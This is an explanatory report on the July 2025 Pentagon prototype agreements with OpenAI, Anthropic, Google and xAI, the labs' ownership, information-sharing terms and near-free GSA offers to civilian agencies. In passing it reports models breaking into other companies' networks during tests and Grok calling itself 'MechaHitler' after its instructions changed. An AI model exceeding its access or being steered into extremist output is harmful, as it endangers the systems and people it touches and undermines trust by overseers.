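# Parallel national-security contracts between frontier AI labs and the US government

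## The companies, the buyers and what independence means

A few American companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks from plain instructions. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed agreements with four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, on nearly the same terms. Each agreement is worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of records from those deals, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision. Labs have also offered civilian agencies near-free access to their models, joined infrastructure projects with state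 backing and accepted government review of new models. They still compete hard for customers, but it is an open question whether rivals that serve one government in this way remain independent of it and of one another.

### Who owns the labs

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary four years later. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement since a reorganisation in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and weigh interests beyond those of its shareholders. When the reorganisation closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has since invested a further $30 billion in three instalments during 2026, raising its holding to about 13%, according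 to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake, because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on the Foundation's board.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. It listed on the stock market in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They therefore cannot vote out its management. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. A long-term benefit trust can elect or remove a majority of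 the board (*What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, AP, 2026).

Google develops its Gemini models inside a much larger business. Its parent company, Alphabet, has been public for two decades, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is no longer a separate company. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed both in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies. The unit took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By then SpaceX had raised $75 billion in an initial public offering (Ruwitch, 2026,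 *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

Musk held 48.4% of SpaceX's equity in August, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, but Semafor put his share of the votes at 85%. The gap comes from a class of stock that carries ten votes a share and, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), elects a majority of the board. The group may grow again, as the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, have set up committees to explore a merger, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*.

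### The government's side

The Pentagon is the buyer with the most money. Its budget reached $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026, and AI accounts for a modest but growing part of that, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. The office wants more than software from the labs. Google's 2025 agreement, for example, commits the company to inform the office's strategy on advanced AI.

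The General Services Administration handles purchasing for much of the civilian government. Its OneGov programme negotiates with technology suppliers as though all federal agencies were a single customer, which gives it more bargaining power than any one agency has. The Energy Department, a less obvious partner, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and owns seventeen national laboratories, some of which run the world's fastest supercomputers, so it can be a customer for AI, a scientific collaborator and a landlord for data centres.

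The White House buys little itself, but it can direct all the other government buyers at once. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, he complained that the company had tried to make the military obey its terms of service. The order also applied to civilian agencies that had no part in the military's dispute with Anthropic.

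These bodies use different legal instruments. The July 2025 deals are *prototype agreements*, formally "other transaction agreements", which Congress created so that the Pentagon could have new technology built and tested without following most ordinary procurement rules. The two sides negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the results and what the product may do. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon originally chose the company competitively, it can award the company a larger production contract without holding another competition. Under a *schedule contract*, the General Services Administration agrees prices and standard terms with a supplier once, and any agency can then order on those terms, though none has to.

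Press reports usually give a contract's *ceiling*, which is the most it can pay. The *obligation* is the money the government has committed so far, and it can be a small fraction of the ceiling. The $200 million figure for each of the 2025 agreements is a ceiling.

Some of the work takes place on *classified networks*, government computer systems cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon has certified both Claude and Grok for them. A lab may know little about what users do with its model there. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know.

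The wording of the contract therefore matters, because a lab that cannot monitor its model in use has to rely on the customer's promises. Labs attach *usage limits* to their products, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. These published limits bind the government only to the extent that the contract includes them. The Pentagon says it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by Toh and Ayoub. Its preferred "any lawful use" term would let it use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the lab's own rules.

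### From barring military work to seeking it

A few years earlier, the labs' rules would have prohibited much of this. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to put DeepMind's technology to military use. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) recounts this history and notes that the pledge never excluded military customers altogether. OpenAI's terms went further and prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the ban in 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its commitment to avoid surveillance and technologies meant mainly to injure people.

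Hays gives several reasons for the change. Models had become very expensive to build, and defence contracts can pay for years. Investors had begun to describe military work as patriotic, and large layoffs had made employees less willing to protest. It is hard to say which reason counted most, because much of the evidence on motive comes from investors and unnamed insiders. By November 2024, two months before the second Trump administration took office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (the owner of Facebook, which makes the Llama models) had all announced that military work with their models was acceptable. The administration therefore did not have to persuade them to sell to the Pentagon, and its later disputes were about the conditions of sale.

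### Separate companies and one authority

People who worry about concentrated power over AI are often somewhat reassured that several companies build it. If one lab agrees to build something dangerous or oppressive, another may decline, and a customer who dislikes one lab's rules can go elsewhere. That reassurance depends on each company making its own decisions. Four labs that take direction from one authority amount to one centre of power, even if they are separate companies.

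Companies form an *integrated bloc* when they keep separate names and owners but one authority sets their conduct on the matters the state cares about. Selling to the same customer or signing similar contracts is not enough, because suppliers in many industries do both and still act independently. A bloc does not require government ownership. It could result from *soft nationalization*, which means government control of private companies through contracts, security rules and pressure. A bloc could also be partial. Labs might follow a single policy on military use while still competing over prices, staff and office customers. Whether the labs form a bloc is a separate question from why they behave alike, which could be because of state pressure, common incentives or imitation.

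Two kinds of ties bear on the labs' independence. Each lab is tied to the state through contracts, clearances, regulation and personal connections. The labs are also tied to one another, through deals that involve far larger sums than the Pentagon agreements. Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity, as Fortune (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing. Anthropic has also promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for.

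According to Lichtenberg, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this lets the cloud companies see its pricing. Microsoft, which held more than a quarter of OpenAI at the 2025 reorganisation, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the stock offering.

These commercial ties would exist even if the government bought nothing, so they are not evidence that the state directs anyone. But the government could still use them to put pressure on one company through another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and SpaceX depends on federal agencies for a fifth of its revenue. An administration that wanted to pressure Anthropic could, in principle, do so through the companies that rent it computers.

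Six tests help to separate ordinary business with the government from direction by it.

| Test | Question | A sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Would losing government support threaten the firm? | Federal agencies supply revenue or capital that the firm could not replace |
| Terms of use | Who writes the conditions on what a model may do? | The "any lawful use" term displaces the lab's own usage limits |
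| Release decisions | Who decides which models come out, and who gets them? | A finished model waits for an official's consent |
| Information and staff | How much knowledge and how many people do the two sides share? | The lab's engineers work inside military commands |
| Ownership | Who owns the shares, and who controls the votes? | The government holds stock or a veto |
| Ability to refuse | Can the firm turn the government down and carry on? | A refusal drives away private customers and investors too |

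The labs differ widely in how much they depend on federal money. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue at about $18.7 billion, including xAI and X, so the fifth that comes from the federal government is worth roughly $3.7 billion. SpaceX's government business rests on rockets and satellites, and the Pentagon also has reason for caution because the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security launches that year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, even at its full $200 million ceiling, would cover less than five days of the company's payments to SpaceX. Losing that contract could endanger Anthropic only through the effect on its other customers, its suppliers or its access to capital.

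Shared information and staff are easy to find but harder to interpret. The 2025 agreements provide for briefings in both directions, some of them classified, and a February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the labs are far more closely integrated into military AI development than outsiders had understood. But under the same documents, the labs also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to this, arguing that companies should not judge their own risks. If Khlaaf is right, the companies have some influence over the state, which is a different problem from the government directing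 them as a bloc.

Ownership is the clearest evidence of separation. A nonprofit's board controls OpenAI, the co-founders control Anthropic, Page and Brin hold the voting power at Alphabet, and Musk holds it at SpaceX. The US government does not appear among the major shareholders of any of the four. But ownership is a poor guide to what a company will do when its largest potential customer, which is also its regulator, makes a demand.

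For that reason, the ability to refuse deserves more weight than the other tests. The other tests measure how a government can pressure a lab, while a refusal shows what happens when it does. Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract term and lost its federal customers by presidential order, yet about nine months later investors bought its shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation. It had a large private business to rely on, and a lab without one might not survive the same choice.

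## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of July 2025

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon began in talks about extending an agreement that the company had willingly signed the summer before. OpenAI, Google and xAI had each signed a matching agreement. The Pentagon made OpenAI's award on 16 June 2025 and the other three on 14 July. It announced all four on 14 July, so accounts usually date the whole set to July.

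### What the Pentagon ordered

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), part of the Pentagon's daily list of larger contracts, includes three AI awards. Each company is to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges". The work covers both warfighting and "enterprise" tasks, meaning office functions common to any large organisation. The entries differ only in the companies' names, locations and contract numbers, and they repeat, almost word for word, the notice that the department had issued for OpenAI a month earlier.

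The list of July recipients includes AIQ Phase LLC, a little-known San Francisco company, but not xAI. xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase, since the Pentagon announced three new awards that day and the other two went to Anthropic and Google.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), gives the aim as "agentic AI workflows" for a range of missions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* uses holiday planning to explain the term. An ordinary chatbot can suggest an itinerary and hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with the customer's credit card. The military had already tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted but did not completely ban projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

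The contract papers that The Intercept obtained describe a more openly military purpose. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" throughout the armed forces, in fields from logistics to intelligence and combat.

OpenAI emphasised health care for service members and their families, the analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defence. Google offered the Pentagon its AI chips, its data centres across the continental United States, and Agentspace, its product for running AI agents (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). Anthropic highlighted Claude Gov, its models for government customers, and xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government on the day of the announcement.

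OpenAI also said publicly that every use under the contract had to comply with its usage policies. If that was accurate, the lab's usage limits applied to its Pentagon work in 2025, which counts in favour of its independence on the terms-of-use test. However, The Intercept quotes no clause from the original agreement that would confirm OpenAI's statement.

### How much money the Pentagon committed

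At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of each agreement's $200 million ceiling. That came to about $8 million across the four agreements, which would reach their combined ceiling of $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option.

The official notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, allowing about a year for the work. When OpenAI's award was announced, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this short schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which can spread their headline sums over as much as a decade. But Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and the spending records support this. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, lists an end date of 14 July 2027 for the agreements with Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*).

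OpenAI's record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, is the most recent, last updated on 31 March 2026. It shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the obligation by one dollar, to $1,999,999. More than nine months into a contract that news reports had valued at $200 million, the recorded commitment was still about $2 million. The records for the other three companies date from August 2025, a month after signing, so they would not show any later payments.

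The Pentagon may have spent more than these records show. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, writes that prototype agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main website for public spending, because they fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations. Another federal database did cover them, but the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to it. Poulson found that OpenAI's largest public federal payout came from a contract almost nobody had noticed, a one-year agreement to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters. HigherGov lists the contract's full value of $3.5 million as obligated in October 2025, which is 75% more than the amount committed under OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement.

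Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small compared with the labs' other revenue. Spread evenly over two years, it would be $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The table shows the same comparison for the other labs. Anthropic's figure is several months old and comes from an investor who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report Poulson cites. Alphabet's figure is its reported revenue for the year before the award.

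| Company | Revenue | Ceiling ($100 million a year) | Known obligation ($1 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion, annualized, November 2026 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Anthropic | About $19 billion, annualized, March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| SpaceX, including xAI and X | About $18.7 billion, 2025 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $350 billion, 2024 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

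At its late-2026 rate, OpenAI takes in $2 million roughly every 21 minutes. The agreement was larger relative to its revenue when the company signed it. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion in June 2025, so $100 million a year would have been 1% of it. The company had also raised $40 billion from investors that March.

The money could have mattered most to xAI, which in July 2025 was not yet part of SpaceX and had little revenue of its own. Receiving $100 million a year would have been useful, but the $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have committed would not have made much difference even to xAI.

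The deals are small for the Pentagon too. Paying all four companies the maximum would cost it $400 million a year, about 0.04% of its trillion-dollar budget. The Brennan Center notes that much of the Pentagon's AI spending has gone to two other companies, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons alone for the 2026 budget year. The prototype agreements don't make any of the four labs financially dependent on the government.

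### What the labs and the Pentagon agreed to share

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal group that helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, has posted the original agreements and later amendments online, many of them heavily redacted. The Pentagon and OpenAI say that two of the documents, which contain disputed wording about how often a model may refuse requests, were drafts that the government handed over by mistake.

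The information-sharing provision commits both sides to more than a software sale would require. The shared activities include tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The table separates the terms that The Intercept attributes to all the companies from those it attributes to Google alone.

| Who provides it | What the agreements call for | Companies |
|---|---|---|
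| The Pentagon | Datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI | All four |
| The labs | Briefings on model performance, current and likely uses, and future trends | All four |
| The labs | Feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI | All four |
| The labs | Risk forecasts and "threat ideation exercises", in which staff imagine what could go wrong | All four |
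| Both sides | Tabletop exercises with the labs' engineers and policy experts | All four |
| Both sides | Repeated refinement of models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | All four |
| Google | Briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" | Google |
| Google | Several seminars on "responsible AI" | Google |

The terms listed for Google may not be unique to it. The Intercept mentions the seminars as an example, and similar duties in the other agreements may be redacted.

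The redactions also hide what the labs built. The Pentagon added products to its order as the project went on, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Much more is public about the meetings the two sides planned than about the resulting software.

The provision allows the Pentagon to brief the labs on its missions and on threats in order "to inform development / release of technologies". This gives officials a regular opportunity to tell a lab what they hope or fear from an unreleased model, which could influence whether the lab releases it. The provision does not give officials a veto, so the lab could still release the model against their wishes. But a company that has just heard a classified briefing about a threat may find it harder to ignore those wishes, and outsiders would have no way to find out whether the briefing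 changed its plans.

Under the provision, each lab is supposed to tell the Pentagon how well its models perform and where it thinks the technology is heading. Officials who hear this from all four companies may understand the state of the competition better than any one company does. The published wording describes exchanges between each lab and the Pentagon. It does not require the labs to share information with one another, and it does not specify whether they attend the same tabletop exercises.

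The two sides of a prototype agreement can negotiate almost everything, which makes the similarity between the four agreements a little more telling, though matching terms do not by themselves make the companies a bloc. The four companies have rather different public attitudes to military work, yet all accepted the same information-sharing arrangement. Either none of them objected to it or none thought it worth the trouble to object.

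### Why a small contract can matter

The clearest commercial reason to sign is that a larger production contract may follow without another competition. HigherGov lists all four prototype awards as competed, so the labs appear to qualify for such a contract. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, sees the inclusion of the largest AI developers in prototype contracts as a sign that awards could be high-value in the long run.

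The labs also benefit from access to the Pentagon's test datasets and adoption plans, which give them an idea of how a very large customer measures their products and what it will want next. Start-ups outside the programme have to guess at both.

Classified work adds another barrier for newcomers, because security clearances for staff and official authorisation for computer systems take time to get. Google and Anthropic had a head start. Kelly notes that Google's Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud service that can run without an internet connection, already had a Top Secret authorisation and had recently gained Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for secret data. Anthropic's Claude had been available on classified networks since 2024, through Palantir and Amazon. The agreements opened up more classified work. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for the AI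 tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

The awards also helped the labs present themselves as government suppliers. OpenAI and xAI used theirs to launch business units for public-sector customers. The benefit is hard to quantify, but a company that can handle military data can more easily reassure a cautious civilian agency.

Payments under the agreements are also a poor measure of how much the military uses a lab's models. The Pentagon's announcement mentions several other channels, including an Army system that offers staff a choice of language models and the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting. Palantir runs Maven, and Poulson writes that Anthropic's model supported it during the war with Iran. So a lab can be important to military operations while its own Pentagon contract remains almost unfunded.

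A $2 million contract could have effects far out of proportion to its price if the government is using such agreements to set the rules for military AI. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), argues that the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set those rules in their contracts instead of through laws or regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it is well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress does not vote on the terms, and in this case the public learned of them more than a year later because a news outlet sued.

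### Two objections to the arrangement

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how far the labs and the Pentagon collaborate. She was most struck by the terms under which engineers were "working in lockstep with the department of war" on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The 2025 agreements partly support this reading, since they provide for classified briefings, shared test data and joint work on refining models, a closer relationship than most software suppliers have with their customers. The 2026 amendment that allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside military commands is better evidence for the stronger claim of "lockstep".

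Goodfriend also doubts the limits that the labs say they have placed on military use. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic declared "red lines" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after they signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". The red lines and the contracts may be compatible. The contracts name autonomous systems as one area in which the labs would refine their models, and the term could cover an unarmed supply vehicle or a drone that inspects runways as well as a weapon. The visible text neither shows nor rules out that a lab agreed to build something it now says it refuses to build, and the descriptions that could settle the matter are redacted.

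Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to a narrower part of the deal, the risk forecasting. The contracts' stated justification is that the labs "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf doubts this. She thinks the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A military that fears losing an arms race will probably buy more AI. She also questions whether the labs are competent to design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests.

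There is still a reasonable case for asking the labs, because they see new models months before anyone else and know about failures that outsiders have had no chance to find. Without their advice, the Pentagon would be worse informed. The contracts also ask them to help the military understand risks, which leaves the decision with officials. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where officials cannot check the advice they receive.

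When the Pentagon announced the awards, Khlaaf told the military technology news outlet DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the schedule of the four contracts seemed to allow. The Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office in half. She argued that commercial models pose a greater security threat than models built for military use, and that the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. She cited Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before the award, after xAI changed its instructions. Khlaaf took the episode as evidence that a company, or an enemy who gained access, could push a model towards whatever views it liked.

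She recommends independent assessment, which she describes as a long-standing requirement for military systems whose failure could kill people. Nothing in the four agreements prevents the Pentagon from commissioning it, but a smaller testing office has less capacity to do so, and the military may come to rely on the labs' own judgement because it has no alternative.

### Why the Pentagon chose four suppliers

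One reason the Pentagon's announcement gives for working with the labs is its "commercial-first approach", in which the military adapts products that companies already sell before it pays for new ones. Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this would speed up the use of advanced AI in combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon also wanted help from the labs' engineers, whose skills it would struggle to hire, and wanted the companies to learn more about national-security problems. It planned to work with the General Services Administration on purchasing.

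The Pentagon's preference for companies like OpenAI and Google predates the current administration and the current models. Breaking Defense traces it to reformers in Congress who wanted alternatives to the traditional arms manufacturers, and to Ash Carter, President Obama's last defence secretary, who created a Pentagon office to deal with Silicon Valley. Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, has ordered the armed forces to buy more commercial technology.

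These are reasons to buy from AI companies in general. The announcement gives less explanation of why the Pentagon wanted four, but political pressure probably played a part. In May 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged the Pentagon to ensure competition for AI contracts as Musk's Grok was gaining ground. According to Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI*, the July awards addressed such concerns. An award to xAI alone would have looked like a favour to Musk, who had until recently been one of Trump's closest advisers. The spending records do not give the number of bidders, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the companies had to compete.

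Buying from several labs also lets the Pentagon test the models against one another before it commits large sums, and leaves it less exposed if one company falls behind. Having several suppliers may help with the problem Khlaaf describes, because officials can compare four risk forecasts and each lab has some reason to point out weaknesses in a rival's model. The comparison would be less useful for checking claims that benefit all four labs, such as warnings that the United States must adopt AI faster than China.

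The presence of three other suppliers weakens any lab's threat to walk away. A sole supplier can hold up the whole programme by objecting to a contract term. When Anthropic objected in early 2026, its three competitors had been building prototypes under the same terms since the previous summer, and the Pentagon soon reached agreements with all of them.

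## Near-free access for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies also got a choice of suppliers at almost no cost. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) put products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The GSA also began announcing OneGov offers that month, which let a whole agency use a lab's models for a dollar or less.

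### The offers and what replaced them

GSA started with ChatGPT and encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI. Anthropic matched the price, and GSA opened the Claude offer to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google and xAI charged less. GSA promoted xAI's Grok deal as its cheapest and longest so far.

| Product | 2025 price | Original length | Who could order | Terms in late November 2026 |
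|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | Federal agencies | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | Up to one year | All three branches | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | One year | Federal agencies | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

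The most expensive offer cost an entire agency only 58 cents more than the cheapest, so the falling prices are little evidence of competition. The labs' real costs were running the models and providing the help included in their offers. OpenAI supplied training, Anthropic technical support and xAI a team of engineers.

Two of the four labs have stopped charging nominal prices. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has charged agencies by usage, at half its normal rate, under a 27-month agreement. It bills by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, and counts both the model's input and its output. GSA says there is no platform fee or minimum order. OpenAI is also waiving its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

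The reseller Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* advertised 10 August 2026 as the end date for Claude's $1 price, but the price lasted longer. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA's website showed a final extension to 31 October. Four days before that deadline, GSA announced the 40% discount. Like OpenAI's, it also covers state, local and tribal governments.

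Google has kept its nominal price and extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The current price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, also includes Perplexity, an AI search company, at 25 cents per agency until March 2027. (GSA now calls AI "super intelligence", hence the title.)

### How Claude came back

President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic took Claude off GSA's list, but by September GSA was advertising it for $1 again. In October, GSA signed a broader deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement of the deal, *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), does not mention the order, and Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports no formal reversal of it.

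The most plausible explanation is that the order stopped having effect outside the Pentagon while Anthropic fought the government in court, either because of the litigation or because officials stopped enforcing it. Wilkinson says the company's relations with the rest of the government appear solid. By then, the Department of Health and Human Services had given Anthropic a contract without competition.

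Whatever the reason, an order addressed to the entire government had stopped constraining GSA within seven months. Anthropic's refusal therefore looks less costly than it did in the spring, at least in the civilian market. Anthropic says that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February. But the order was issued that month, so an unusually low starting point may exaggerate the growth.

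### How a nominal price can create dependence

A price of $1 removes the main obstacle to adoption. An agency normally has to find money in its budget, compare suppliers and justify its choice, but no one has to justify spending $1. Staff begin to use the model for drafting, research and programming, and they learn which requests it handles well. Much, but not all, of that skill would carry over to a rival's model.

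The next steps are harder to reverse. Technical staff connect the model to the agency's records, write standing instructions for it and build their own tools around it. Security officials then have to approve the arrangement. GSA requires cloud suppliers to have, or be seeking, authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's common security review. An agency may also have to authorise the system. GSA advises agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have granted. Reusing approvals makes it easier to move to another established lab, but does little for a newcomer without any.

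When the offer expires, the agency must weigh the price of renewal against the cost of retraining staff, rebuilding tools and repeating security reviews. The supplier can exceed a rival's price by roughly the cost of switching before the agency has a financial reason to leave.

Laura Stanton, who was acting head of GSA's purchasing arm when OpenAI renewed, described much of this sequence as progress. She said that agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long acquisition, and that charging by use was "the next logical step" as they built AI into their regular operations. xAI's 2025 offer already included a path to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. Wilkinson writes that agencies are now dealing with "dependency on promotional pricing".

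A hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff, 6,000 of whom use ChatGPT, illustrates the costs. Of these users, 5,500 are ordinary users who each use 50,000 tokens a day, or about twenty exchanges involving a few pages of text. The other 500 run agents that write software or work through case files, and each uses 5 million tokens a day. The calculation uses 220 working days a year and an average list price of $5 per million tokens. All the figures are assumptions except the 50% discount and the $15 licence fee, which are OpenAI's actual terms.

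| Period | Token charges | Licence fees | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory year | Included | Included | $1 |
| Until December 2028 | $1.53 million | Waived | $1.53 million |
| 2029, if full prices return | $3.05 million | $1.08 million | $4.13 million |

The 500 heavy users account for 90% of the token charges. Without them, the discounted bill would be about $150,000. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom Wilkinson quotes, warns that a small group of "power users" can generate a disproportionate share of costs. Gartner, another research firm, says such bills are hard to predict because suppliers do not explain clearly how they count tokens. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

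Suppose that in 2029 a rival offers the same service for 20% less, which would save the agency about $830,000 a year. Retraining 6,000 people for four hours each, at $60 an hour, would cost $1.44 million. Rebuilding tools and repeating security reviews might cost another $1 million. The agency would need almost three years to recover these costs, so many managers would stay. However, token prices may well fall before 2029, and a rival could pay for part of the move to win the business.

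### Who depends on whom

The introductory offers did not make the labs dependent on civilian agencies, because they brought in only a few dollars per agency. Charging real prices could make the labs dependent. Anthropic's announcement puts the savings from its new 40% discount at an estimated $1 billion. To save that much, governments would have to buy services worth $2.5 billion at list price and pay $1.5 billion for them.

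Spread over the roughly 26 months until January 2029, that comes to about $700 million a year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, if paid to its full ceiling over two years, would bring in a seventh as much per year. The savings estimate is in effect a sales forecast, and it may be too high. Even if it is right, $700 million would be less than 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in March 2026. Losing its civilian agency customers would have a noticeable effect on Anthropic, but the company could survive it.

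The evidence on actual use is thin. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. GSA says its agreements have expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations are users, and that use by federal civilian agencies rose roughly twentyfold in a year. All these figures come from sellers or from the agency that runs the programme. The two largest measure access rather than use, and none shows how many agencies have changed supplier.

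Two of Anthropic's success stories suggest that switching suppliers may cost less than in the worked example. When Utah gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to 34 developers, 80% had it working within half an hour. A developer for another state government moved nearly 900 software functions to a new framework in two days, which the state had expected to take a month. If those cases are typical, AI can do much of the work of replacing one AI supplier with another. But Anthropic chose the examples, and neither involved leaving Claude for a competitor.

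GSA has also negotiated some protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), the deal includes most-favoured pricing, a promise that comparable customers will not get better terms. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and both will review progress after a year. The data should help GSA negotiate the next renewal. Because there is no minimum order, an agency can also move its work to another provider if its own systems allow.

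### Selling below cost

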